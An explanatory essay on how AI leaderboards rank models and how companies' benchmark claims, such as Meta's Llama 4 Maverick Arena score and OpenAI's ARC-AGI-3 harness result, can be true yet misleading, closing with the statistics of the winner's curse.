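# Leaderboard Competition and the Honesty of AI Capability Claims

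## What AI leaderboards are and how they rank models

An AI leaderboard is a public list that ranks AI models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, on a common measure. The measure may be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), several benchmarks combined, or the votes of people who have compared the models' answers. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Sayed and Schuldt (2025) attribute the popularity of leaderboards to convenience, since one table shows a researcher or a buyer which models currently do best. Developers also watch leaderboards because a high rank can bring customers and investment, and they cite their ranks as evidence of what their models can do.

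Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) applied this law in an audit of Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard that ranks models by votes. The site's operators disputed the findings.

AI rankings are older than chatbots. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009, let research teams compare how accurately their programs named the object in a picture, and GLUE did the same for English comprehension tasks in 2018. Two leaderboards for the new language models appeared in 2023. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, gave every model the same questions in the same order. Chatbot Arena, which began as a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the public to vote. Singh and colleagues think it rose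 so quickly because multiple-choice exams no longer resembled how people used the models. The project moved to its own website in September 2024, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024), and later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena, with more than five million monthly users. The newest leaderboards are indexes from two testing organisations, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, which merge many benchmarks into a single number.

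### Tests with known answers

The simplest benchmark is an exam with an answer key. MMLU, for years a standard one, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Tasks without a single right answer need more elaborate scoring rules, and the same work can score higher under a more lenient rule. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes several such rules. FrontierCode 2.0 consists of 132 changes to real software projects. Automatic tests and a second language model grade the results, and failing any essential check reduces the score for that task to zero. AutomationBench-AA consists of 657 office chores in simulated business software. A model earns partial credit for the objectives it completes, but loses all of that credit if it breaks something it should have left alone.

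The score also depends on the harness, meaning the software, tools and instructions around a model during a test. For AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long business projects, Artificial Analysis uses its own harness, Stirrup. The model gets a tool for running code on an isolated computer without internet access. It has up to 500 turns per task, and each command can run for up to 20 minutes. It also gets fixed instructions, including one not to give up merely because a task is hard. A tester who allowed 50 turns or added a web search would be running a different test. Two scores on the same benchmark are therefore comparable only if the harnesses match or their differences don't matter, and such differences often matter for tasks that take hundreds of steps.

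Then there is chance. The tasks in a benchmark are a sample from all the similar tasks its makers could have written, and most models vary their answers from one run to the next. The usual measure of the resulting uncertainty is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. For a score that is a simple share of tasks solved, the formula is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

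where p is the share solved and n the number of tasks. Suppose a model solves 78% of 500 tasks. The standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500), or about 0.019, which is 1.9 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either way covers about 95% of such chance variation, so the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 74% to 82%. If a rival takes a different set of 500 tasks and scores 80%, the uncertainty in the gap between them is larger still, about 2.6 points, and the rival's lead is weak evidence of anything. Testing both models on the same tasks usually helps, because a hard batch then hurts both.

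Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many tasks. That is expensive for benchmarks on which each task can occupy a model for hours, and some of the hardest benchmarks are small. The benchmarks that Artificial Analysis combined in November 2026 ranged from 40 research-level physics problems to 3,000 factual questions. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is about 8 points on the physics problems and less than 1 on the factual questions. Artificial Analysis runs the physics problems five times, which averages out the model's own variability but leaves the number of problems at 40. The formula also treats the tasks as independent. The 91 tasks of AA-Briefcase come from only four business scenarios and share files within each, so a model that struggles with one scenario may fail many tasks together, and the formula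 would understate the uncertainty of a simple count of successes.

### Votes between two anonymous answers

Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes rather than by an answer key. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply or declares a tie. The names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes do not count if they are cast after the names appear or in the mode where visitors choose the two models themselves.

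Ranking the models by their share of wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength number per competitor. If π (the Greek letter pi, here just a label) stands for strength, then

P(i beats j) = πi / (πi + πj)

A model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 1 in three votes out of four. In practice, the votes are known, and a computer searches for the strengths that make them most probable. Suppose model A wins 200 of 300 votes against B, and B wins 300 of 400 against C. Strengths of 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C fit both results exactly. They also imply that A should beat C in 6 votes out of 7, or about 86%, even though the two never met.

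Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the site can report them on any convenient scale. The Arena score uses the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On 22 November 2026, the text ranking of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. Leaving ties aside, a seven-point lead means that Carbon should win about 51 of every 100 votes against Argon. It should win about 54 of every 100 against the tenth model, which had 1,501 points. Ranks four to ten were within 11 points of each other.

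With gaps this small, chance can easily reorder neighbouring models, so Arena now prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, from the model's best possible rank to its worst. Every score has a confidence interval, the range of values that are plausible given the votes. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst is the rank it would have if its score were at the bottom of its interval and all the others were at the top of theirs. Two models whose spreads overlap count as tied, although Arena still lists one above the other.

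This arithmetic rests on assumptions, which Singh and colleagues set out before testing whether the site met them. One is unbiased sampling, meaning that the recorded votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. Showing a model only to people who already like it would violate this assumption. So would publishing only the luckiest of several results, which became the main issue in the Chatbot Arena dispute. The comparisons must also form a connected set. If no chain of votes links one group of models to another, the data can't show which group is stronger. The method also assumes that results aren't circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because a single number per model can't represent that pattern.

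Conditions also have to be stable. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) compares Bradley–Terry scores, which are fitted to the whole record of votes at once, with Elo scores, which change a little after every vote. Elo is the chess rating system that Chatbot Arena used at first. Elo scores adjust when the voters or their requests change, but they never settle. Bradley–Terry scores settle on the true value if there is one, but they do not adapt when conditions change. If visitors who once asked for poems now ask for computer code, a Bradley–Terry score blends the two periods.

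Sources differ on how well Bradley–Terry handles uneven data. Singh and colleagues regard it as more robust than Elo and able to accommodate missing pairings. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of several ranking systems in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when every model had taken part in a similar number of comparisons; otherwise a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a rating system used in competitive video gaming, gave the most consistent results. The two views can be reconciled. A missing pairing does little harm if both models have been compared with many of the same models, but a model with few votes overall has a noisy score, which can rank it too high. LMArena's published ranking code includes a correction for models with fewer votes.

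### Combined indexes

A fixed benchmark becomes saturated as models improve, meaning that the leading models all score near 100% and it can no longer separate them. The Open LLM Leaderboard had to replace its original benchmarks for this reason. Combined indexes can keep the same scale while the tests behind it change.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Version 5.0.1, current in November 2026, combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The company chooses the weight of each benchmark, giving AA-Briefcase 15% and a test on long documents 5%. It also changes the benchmarks often. An earlier version dropped exams on which models were scoring above 90%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests,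 removed one and adjusted the weights, and version 5 followed in the autumn. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, and Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of models, stores them in separate fields. In July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the three leading models came from three companies and were within three points of each other, so different weights might have changed their order. An average can also hide one wildly different result, as the researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out in the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert has argued for reporting the scores of the Olmo models, which the research institute Ai2 develops, individually rather than averaging them.

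Epoch AI lets the data set the weights. Its Capabilities Index borrows from item response theory, a method that school examiners developed to compare pupils who had sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which is the rate at which scores climb with capability. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on the first and 25% on the second, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty sharply, but its scores differ little among models far above it or among models far below it. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties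 and slopes together from the table of known results, so two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they took.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, and it gives a 90% interval for every other model's score. On Globaia, a website that charts the index, the best score rises from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in late 2026, and the company holding the record changes 12 times. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) concede that a single number oversimplifies capability and that the index inherits most of the faults of its benchmarks. Artificial Analysis now publishes a Progress Index, built on the same theory, for comparing models released years apart.

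### Who produces the numbers

A score may come from the model's developer, a leaderboard operator or an independent tester, and the source affects how it should be read. Developers publish scores in their technical reports for new models, and they decide which benchmarks to include and which harness to use. Leaderboard operators apply the same procedure to every model. Stanford University's HELM leaderboards also take no public submissions. University staff choose and test the models, which Sayed and Schuldt worry may shut out smaller laboratories. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI run their own tests, but they also publish figures they didn't measure themselves. Raschka notes that some totals on Artificial Analysis' pages are estimates used until the independent test is done. Epoch AI combines its own results with those from other leaderboards and from developers, and acknowledges that developers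 may pick the flattering ones. It reduces this bias by adding results that are published whether or not they are good, but some bias remains.

Financial ties can also affect a leaderboard's independence. Arena earns its income by selling evaluations to businesses, including the laboratories whose models it ranks. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind Epoch's index, and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, although Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product to which Epoch holds full rights. Readers should know about both arrangements, though neither shows that a ranking is wrong.

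A model listed on a leaderboard may be one of several versions its developer considered releasing. Developers usually finish training with a handful of variants, which differ in their last stages of training and do better on different tasks, and then choose which to release. Arena lets developers test these variants on the public under codenames before choosing. If the developer decides to release a variant and it meets Arena's requirements, Arena adds its score to the public list under the model's official name.

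## What a capability claim asserts, and how a true figure can mislead

A capability claim is a public statement that a model can do something, or does it better than others, resting on a score or a rank. Suppose a company announces that its new model solves 75% of the tasks in a coding benchmark, that its closest competitor solves 74%, and that programmers should therefore switch. The announcement makes five assertions:

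- A particular model earned the score. Readers will assume that it is the model on sale.
- The score comes from a particular test. Readers will assume that the company did not pick the test because of the result.
- The model took the test under certain conditions, which include the number of tries, the tools, the computing effort and the harness.
- The named competitor did worse under comparable conditions.
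- The score reflects an ability that people care about, in this case the ability to do a programmer's work.

Every number in a capability claim can be correct while something the claim asserts is false. Anyone with full records of the test runs could check the details of the model, the test, the conditions and the competitor's result. It is harder to establish whether the score reflects the claimed ability, because that depends on how well the test represents real work.

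### The model: Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. In a launch post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and cited a score of 1417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The score was for "an experimental chat version" and ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

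Al-Dahle's statement was true, but it paired one model's cost with another model's score, and nobody outside Meta could download the model that earned the score. Meta had named its leaderboard entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The label was correct, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges, but Meta did not tell readers that the results came from a different model than the freely available one. Testers worked this out within days, partly because the Maverick they had downloaded behaved differently from the one on the leaderboard site.

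LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, including the requests, answers and votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often used emoticons. When LMArena corrected statistically for length and formatting, the model dropped from second place to fifth. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

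A fall of 30 places is weaker evidence about the released model's quality than it sounds. The Decoder noted that many neighbouring scores were nearly equal, and that some older models ranked above newer and more widely used ones. The ordinary Maverick was ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Artificial Analysis index of the time. The 32nd place does establish, however, that the rank in Meta's announcement belonged to a different model.

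Meta defended itself by telling The Verge, a technology news site, that it experimented with all kinds of versions. This was true, and Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on LMArena before the launch. LMArena's rules also did not forbid customised entries. Al-Dahle attributed the poor results people were getting elsewhere to online services that had not yet set up the model properly. He also denied that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions, writing "we would never do that". That denial answered a separate accusation and, even if true, did not make the LMArena score any more relevant to the released model.

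In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who was leaving the company after more than a decade, gave the Financial Times a more damaging account. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes LeCun as saying, "Results were fudged a little bit". LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If that is right, the problem went beyond one chat leaderboard, because each score in a launch table could be real even though no single model had achieved them all. LeCun was senior enough to know, and added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved. But LeCun also claimed to have had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and was leaving after a quarrel over the company's direction, so this is second-hand testimony from a critic. The distrust lasted,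 and Osmani, writing about Meta's later scores, called it partly a hangover from the Maverick episode.

A developer can also sell one model in two forms. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable is available to the public and has safeguards that block some requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to vetted customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks done by typing commands, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable, with standard errors of up to 2 points. The gap is about twice its own standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The previous pair differed by 3.7 points on an older Terminal-Bench but by only 0.3 on a test of software repairs, according to figures that R&D World (2026) compiled. Because the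 gap varies between tests, a buyer of Fable needs Fable's own score on each one.

### The conditions: computing, tries and harness

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI had built with OpenAI's funding. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had scored below 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI measured the released model's score at about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the discrepancy as a reason to scrutinise benchmark figures.

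One possible explanation is that the problems had changed. Epoch AI pointed out that an earlier version of the collection had 180 problems and the one it used had 290. Chance is not a good explanation for the 15-point gap, because the standard errors are roughly 3 points for 25% of 180 problems and 2 points for 10% of 290. The explanation with the best evidence is that the model itself was different. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that had tested o3 on another benchmark before its release, wrote that the public version was "a different model", tuned for chat and products, and that every version on sale used less computing than the one the foundation had tested. According to BusinessGhana, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI also said in a livestream that the company had adjusted o3 for speed and everyday use. So the December figure may well have been accurate for a system that customers never received.

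Developers now sell several levels of computing effort for one model, and the choice of level can change a score as much as a new model generation would. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. *Life After Llama* reports that Artificial Analysis measured Meta's first Muse Spark model at 39.9% on it in one mode, while Meta reported 58% in a more intensive mode. More effort can also lower a score. FrontierCode penalizes a model for changing files it did not need to touch. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored best on it at medium effort, because at higher settings the model added small improvements nobody had requested.

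OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, its leading model in September 2026, carries the note that scores are "the maximum at any effort". A reader therefore can't assume that one setting of Astra would produce every score in its column.

The number of tries matters as well. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

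A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each try has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five tries. In practice the gain from extra tries is usually smaller, because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without seeing its code, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on a single try, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If every task were equally hard, the same calculation would predict 96% within four tries, but Sol reached 68.7%.

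Repeating a test can inflate the score, depending on how the attempts are counted. For the first Muse Spark, Meta averaged 15 attempts at each problem on one coding benchmark, which makes the score steadier without raising it. On a visual reasoning benchmark, Meta counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. This raises the score, but the benchmark's leaderboard used the same rule. Either method is legitimate if readers know which one was used and competitors' scores were calculated the same way.

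The largest recent dispute was about the harness used to run ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of simple puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness, the "provider adapter". The standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and preserves only the notes the model chooses to write. The adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter.

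OpenAI's launch table showed 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used its own harness, but not that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

OpenAI had a serious argument for its harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published five weeks before the launch, explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once the total passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on the two settings that its coding product and ChatGPT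 use to avoid these losses, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Someone who wants to know how Astra will perform in OpenAI's products should prefer a test with those settings on. ARC Prize accepts that the two harnesses measure different things, and now labels their results separately on its leaderboard.

This justifies testing Astra with the adapter, but not comparing the result with scores that competitors got without anything similar. Strands Agents reported that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in Strands's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands was advertising its product, and its harness may help a model more than OpenAI's does. Still, the result suggests that software accounted for much of Astra's apparent 70-point lead over Opus 5.

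The same score also led to a dispute over the fifth assertion. According to TNW, OpenAI relied on the 99.9% when it declared the era of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. ARC Prize called the result a major advance but declined to draw that conclusion, noting that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

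### The rivals: the Grok 3 chart and borrowed scores

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a chart on which its Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. Grok 3's bars included a consensus score, for which a model answers each question 64 times and only its most common answer counts. This method can raise a score a great deal. A model that finds the right answer in 40% of its tries, and scatters its errors among many wrong answers, will almost always give the right answer most often. The chart gave no consensus score for o3-mini-high. OpenAI employees objected, because o3-mini-high was ahead when each model had a single try. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts in the past. Even if it had, xAI's chart still compared a score based on 64 tries per question with a score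 based on one.

Developers often fill launch tables with competitors' scores that they did not measure themselves. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google uses the scores that other developers report for their own models unless it notes an exception. Anthropic likewise takes most of its figures for competitors from their own publications or from public leaderboards. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) concedes that there is a good reason for this, because a company that tests a competitor's model itself may set it up badly. But Marie argues that borrowing scores gives the new model an advantage. Its developer can search for the best configuration and use the newest harness and the highest effort, while the competitors appear with older results that someone else obtained at lower settings.

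The scores that three companies published for the same two models in the first days of September 2026 show how much the setup matters. Marie compared several of these scores. AutomationBench covers office chores, and OSWorld 2.0 tests using a computer through its screen.

| Model and test | Anthropic's figure | OpenAI's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
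| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |

Meta's figures on AutomationBench are about twice the others for both models. Meta's own Muse Spark 1.3 scored just under 50%, which would look very high beside Anthropic's numbers but ordinary beside Meta's. The OSWorld figures differ partly because OpenAI, according to its notes, used the official tasks and grading in a version that works without internet access, while Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading. A reader who combined rows from two companies' tables would be comparing test procedures as much as models.

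Reporting one model's scores for another can also make a competitor look better than it is. On two tests, OpenAI listed Mythos's scores for Fable, and said so in a footnote. Mythos is the version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also ran the Claude models itself on a medical benchmark, using the benchmark's intended procedure.

A comparison depends on which competitors it includes as well as on their scores. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026 and reported that it scored 75.4% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. The next day, OpenAI published a table in which Astra had the highest DeepSWE score, at 74.1%. The table included Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google had released on the same day as Muse Spark, but left out Muse Spark. Including it would have put Astra second. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for the omission, because Meta was not yet selling the version that had scored 75.4%.

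### The choice of test

Developers regularly drop benchmarks from their reports, often for good reason. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had solved 95% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The September system card for Fable 5.1 has no section on that test, which had little room left for improvement, and replaces an older version of OSWorld with OSWorld 2.0. The card also has no section on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, where Fable 5 had trailed Opus 5 by about three points in OpenAI's table. Readers can't tell from the omission whether Anthropic dropped BrowseComp because of saturation, cost or a disappointing result.

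Reporting results on an old version of a test can also mislead. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reported Terminal-Bench 4.0 in their September launches, but Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* used version 2.1, on which Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 88.8% and Opus 5 scored 86.7%. On version 4.0, Opus 5 scored about 52% and Sol 37%. Since Sol went from slightly ahead of Opus 5 to about 15 points behind, Muse Spark's tie with Sol on version 2.1 is little guide to how Muse Spark would do on version 4.0.

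A company can also publish a weak result in a less prominent place. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 finished ahead of Opus 5 in every category that Anthropic published with its announcement. On DeepSWE, however, Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% and Opus 5 about 74%. Anthropic disclosed the 67.4% itself, but in a system card more than 200 pages long, and few buyers read far enough to find it.

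Some launch tables include benchmarks on which the developer's own model lost. OpenAI's included *Humanity's Last Exam*, on which Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Astra was more than four points behind. Including such results makes the rest of a table more believable, because it shows that the developer didn't report only wins.

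### One coding test, four launches

DeepSWE shows how these problems combine. It has 113 long programming tasks drawn from 91 software projects, and the company Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch so that models could not have seen the answers. Epoch AI describes the standard procedure as running each model through the whole set four times and reporting the share of attempts that pass. In three days, four companies announced models with scores of 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Taken at face value, these scores make Muse Spark the best coding model of the four.

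The version of Muse Spark that scored 75.4% ran at "max", its highest effort setting. Customers could not yet buy that setting, which Meta said it would release after more safety testing, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) found that Datacurve's public leaderboard did not list the model two days after the launch. Meta had run the test itself and taken its competitors' scores from the leaderboard. But it used the leaderboard's harness, mini-swe-agent, which makes this a much closer comparison than OpenAI's on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI did not name the harness it used for Astra on DeepSWE in its notes.

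The differences at the top are also tiny, with Muse Spark leading Astra by 1.3 points, or about one and a half tasks out of 113. The leaderboard prints a 95% range beside each score. *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE*, by entrpi, reproduces an earlier edition in which the range for the leading models was 4 or 5 points either way. Meta gave no range for its result. Fable 5.1 trails Muse Spark by 8 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, but that comparison still mixes two companies' test runs. The launch figures support the view that Muse Spark, Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are close on this kind of work, but they aren't enough to rank the three.

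Anthropic's report on Terminal-Bench 4.0 shows that fuller disclosure is practical. For each Claude model, it gives the harness, effort level, number of attempts and standard error. It also includes the public leaderboard's scores for Anthropic's older models, which are within about two and a half points of Anthropic's own results, so readers have an independent check. However, the Claude models ran in Anthropic's coding product and Sol ran in OpenAI's. The comparison is reasonable for a buyer who would use each model in its maker's product, but it doesn't isolate the models as a researcher might want.

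### False, misleading, careless or mistaken

These cases differ in whether the words were true and in what the company knew, though critics tend to call them all cheating. A false claim is a lie if the company knows it is untrue. A misleading claim is true but will predictably leave ordinary readers with a false belief. Either kind can be careless, if normal checking would have revealed the fault, or an honest mistake, if it would not.

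In April 2025 the tester Artificial Analysis made an honest, or at worst slightly careless, mistake that hurt the developer Meta. It did not accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", which the Llama 4 models often gave. After it changed the rule, Scout's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 36 to 43, and the larger Maverick's rose from 49 to 50. Artificial Analysis had no evident reason to favour either result, and it published the correction.

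OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 is a harder case. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's rate of invented statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and is now 87.8% again. The FrontierMath scores are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests that the test has 41 problems and that the drop of nearly ten points amounted to four of them.

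OpenAI said it had been correcting the figures to give its best estimate of how the models available to users performed. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, found last-minute changes unsurprising, because the model version, the harness and the grading are often still shifting in the days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University were more suspicious. They described how quickly a company can rerun tests under different conditions to get better marketing figures, and complained that OpenAI's technical report did not even give the number of questions in the test of invented statements. The changes fit carelessness better than a plan to deceive, because some favoured Anthropic's models and OpenAI reversed several that had favoured its own. But outsiders cannot rule out selective reporting when a company revises a number without explaining what changed.

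One way to judge whether a footnote is enough is to imagine it in the headline and ask whether readers would still draw the same conclusion. OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode with extra instructions, including one to avoid unrelated cleanup, which the test penalises, and disclosed them in a footnote. Anthropic had found that a similar instruction helped Fable 5.1, but reported the model's score without it. The footnote was adequate disclosure because Astra still scored slightly below Fable 5, so nobody who skipped it would have wrongly concluded that Astra had won.

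The ARC-AGI-3 footnote fails the same test. A headline reading "99.9% with our harness, 7.8% for our previous model without it" would have sounded far less impressive. OpenAI also had reason to foresee the misunderstanding, because its own July experiment had nearly tripled Sol's score by changing the harness. Even journalists missed the footnote. TNW admits that its first article repeated the comparison without the caveat. The claim was misleading, though it would be unfair to call it false, because the figures were true and OpenAI had concealed nothing about Astra's setup. Adding a column with Astra's 62.7% would have corrected the misleading impression.

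Maverick's LMArena score belongs in the same category. Meta disclosed in the announcement that the score came from an experimental version, which is better than a footnote, but a reader would have needed to know that "experimental" meant "not the model you can download". LeCun's allegation is more serious. If Meta printed results from several versions in a single column under the name of one released model, that column was false, and the people who assembled it would have known it was.

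A score that needs far more computing than customers get can be honest or misleading, depending on what the company says it shows. Governments and safety researchers want to know the most a system can do, however much computing it uses, and for them the December result for o3 was useful. It became misleading only as a description of the product OpenAI released in April. By then the company knew the model had changed, and Zhou's remarks in a livestream were a weak correction to a figure the field had been quoting for four months. Meta's "max" score for Muse Spark 1.3 is a milder case, because Meta announced the delay on launch day and described it as short.

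Reporting only what customers can buy does not always produce the more modest claim. On a test of attacking recently discovered weaknesses in web browsers, OpenAI's page first gave Sol 5.5%, then 11.5%, and then 5.5% again. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher figure came from an effort level that it did not sell for Sol. In a footnote on the page, OpenAI now gives another reason for the difference. It says that a limit on the number of steps, which real customers would not face, produced the 5.5%, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra scored 39%, which is about seven times Sol's figure in the table and three and a half times its figure in the footnote.

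## Why the best of many scores is too high

A score can mislead even when the developer named the right model, picked a sensible test and ran it fairly, because people mostly hear about the highest scores. Any benchmark score is a model's true success rate, meaning the share of all similar tasks it would solve, plus a chance error. Across a whole leaderboard these errors roughly cancel, since chance helps some models and hurts others. They don't cancel at the top, because a model usually comes first by being both good and lucky.

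Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions of oil-drilling rights, where the winning bidder was often the company that had most overestimated the amount of oil.

The winner's curse occurs even when every developer takes the test only once. Suppose fifty developers with equally good models each take a test once and publish the result. Each score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the top score will nearly always be too high, because a model with bad luck would not have come first.

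### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Take a benchmark of 500 tasks and ten variants of a model, each with a true success rate of 78%. As before, the standard error of each score is about 1.9 percentage points, or more exactly 1.853. Chance errors of this kind closely follow the bell curve, and the highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.539 standard errors above the middle. The best of the ten scores is therefore too high by an average of

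1.539 × 1.853 ≈ 2.85

or about 2.9 points. The developer would typically publish a score of nearly 81% for a model that solves 78% of such tasks. Choosing among the ten has gained nothing, because they are all equally good.

Real variants are rarely independent. They share most of their training and take the same 500 tasks, so they tend to fail together. Correlation measures this on a scale from 0, for errors that have nothing to do with each other, to 1, for errors that always move together. Each variant's error then has a shared part and a private part. The shared part raises or lowers all ten scores equally, so it can't affect which variant wins, and on average it is zero. Only the private part gives the choice any luck to work on. If every pair of variants has correlation r, the average excess is

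c × standard error × √(1 − r)

where c is the bell-curve figure for the number of variants. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.9, the excess is 2.85 × √0.1, or about 0.9 points. The table gives the excess in points for other numbers of equally good variants on the same 500 tasks.

| Variants | c | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
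| 5 | 1.163 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1.867 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

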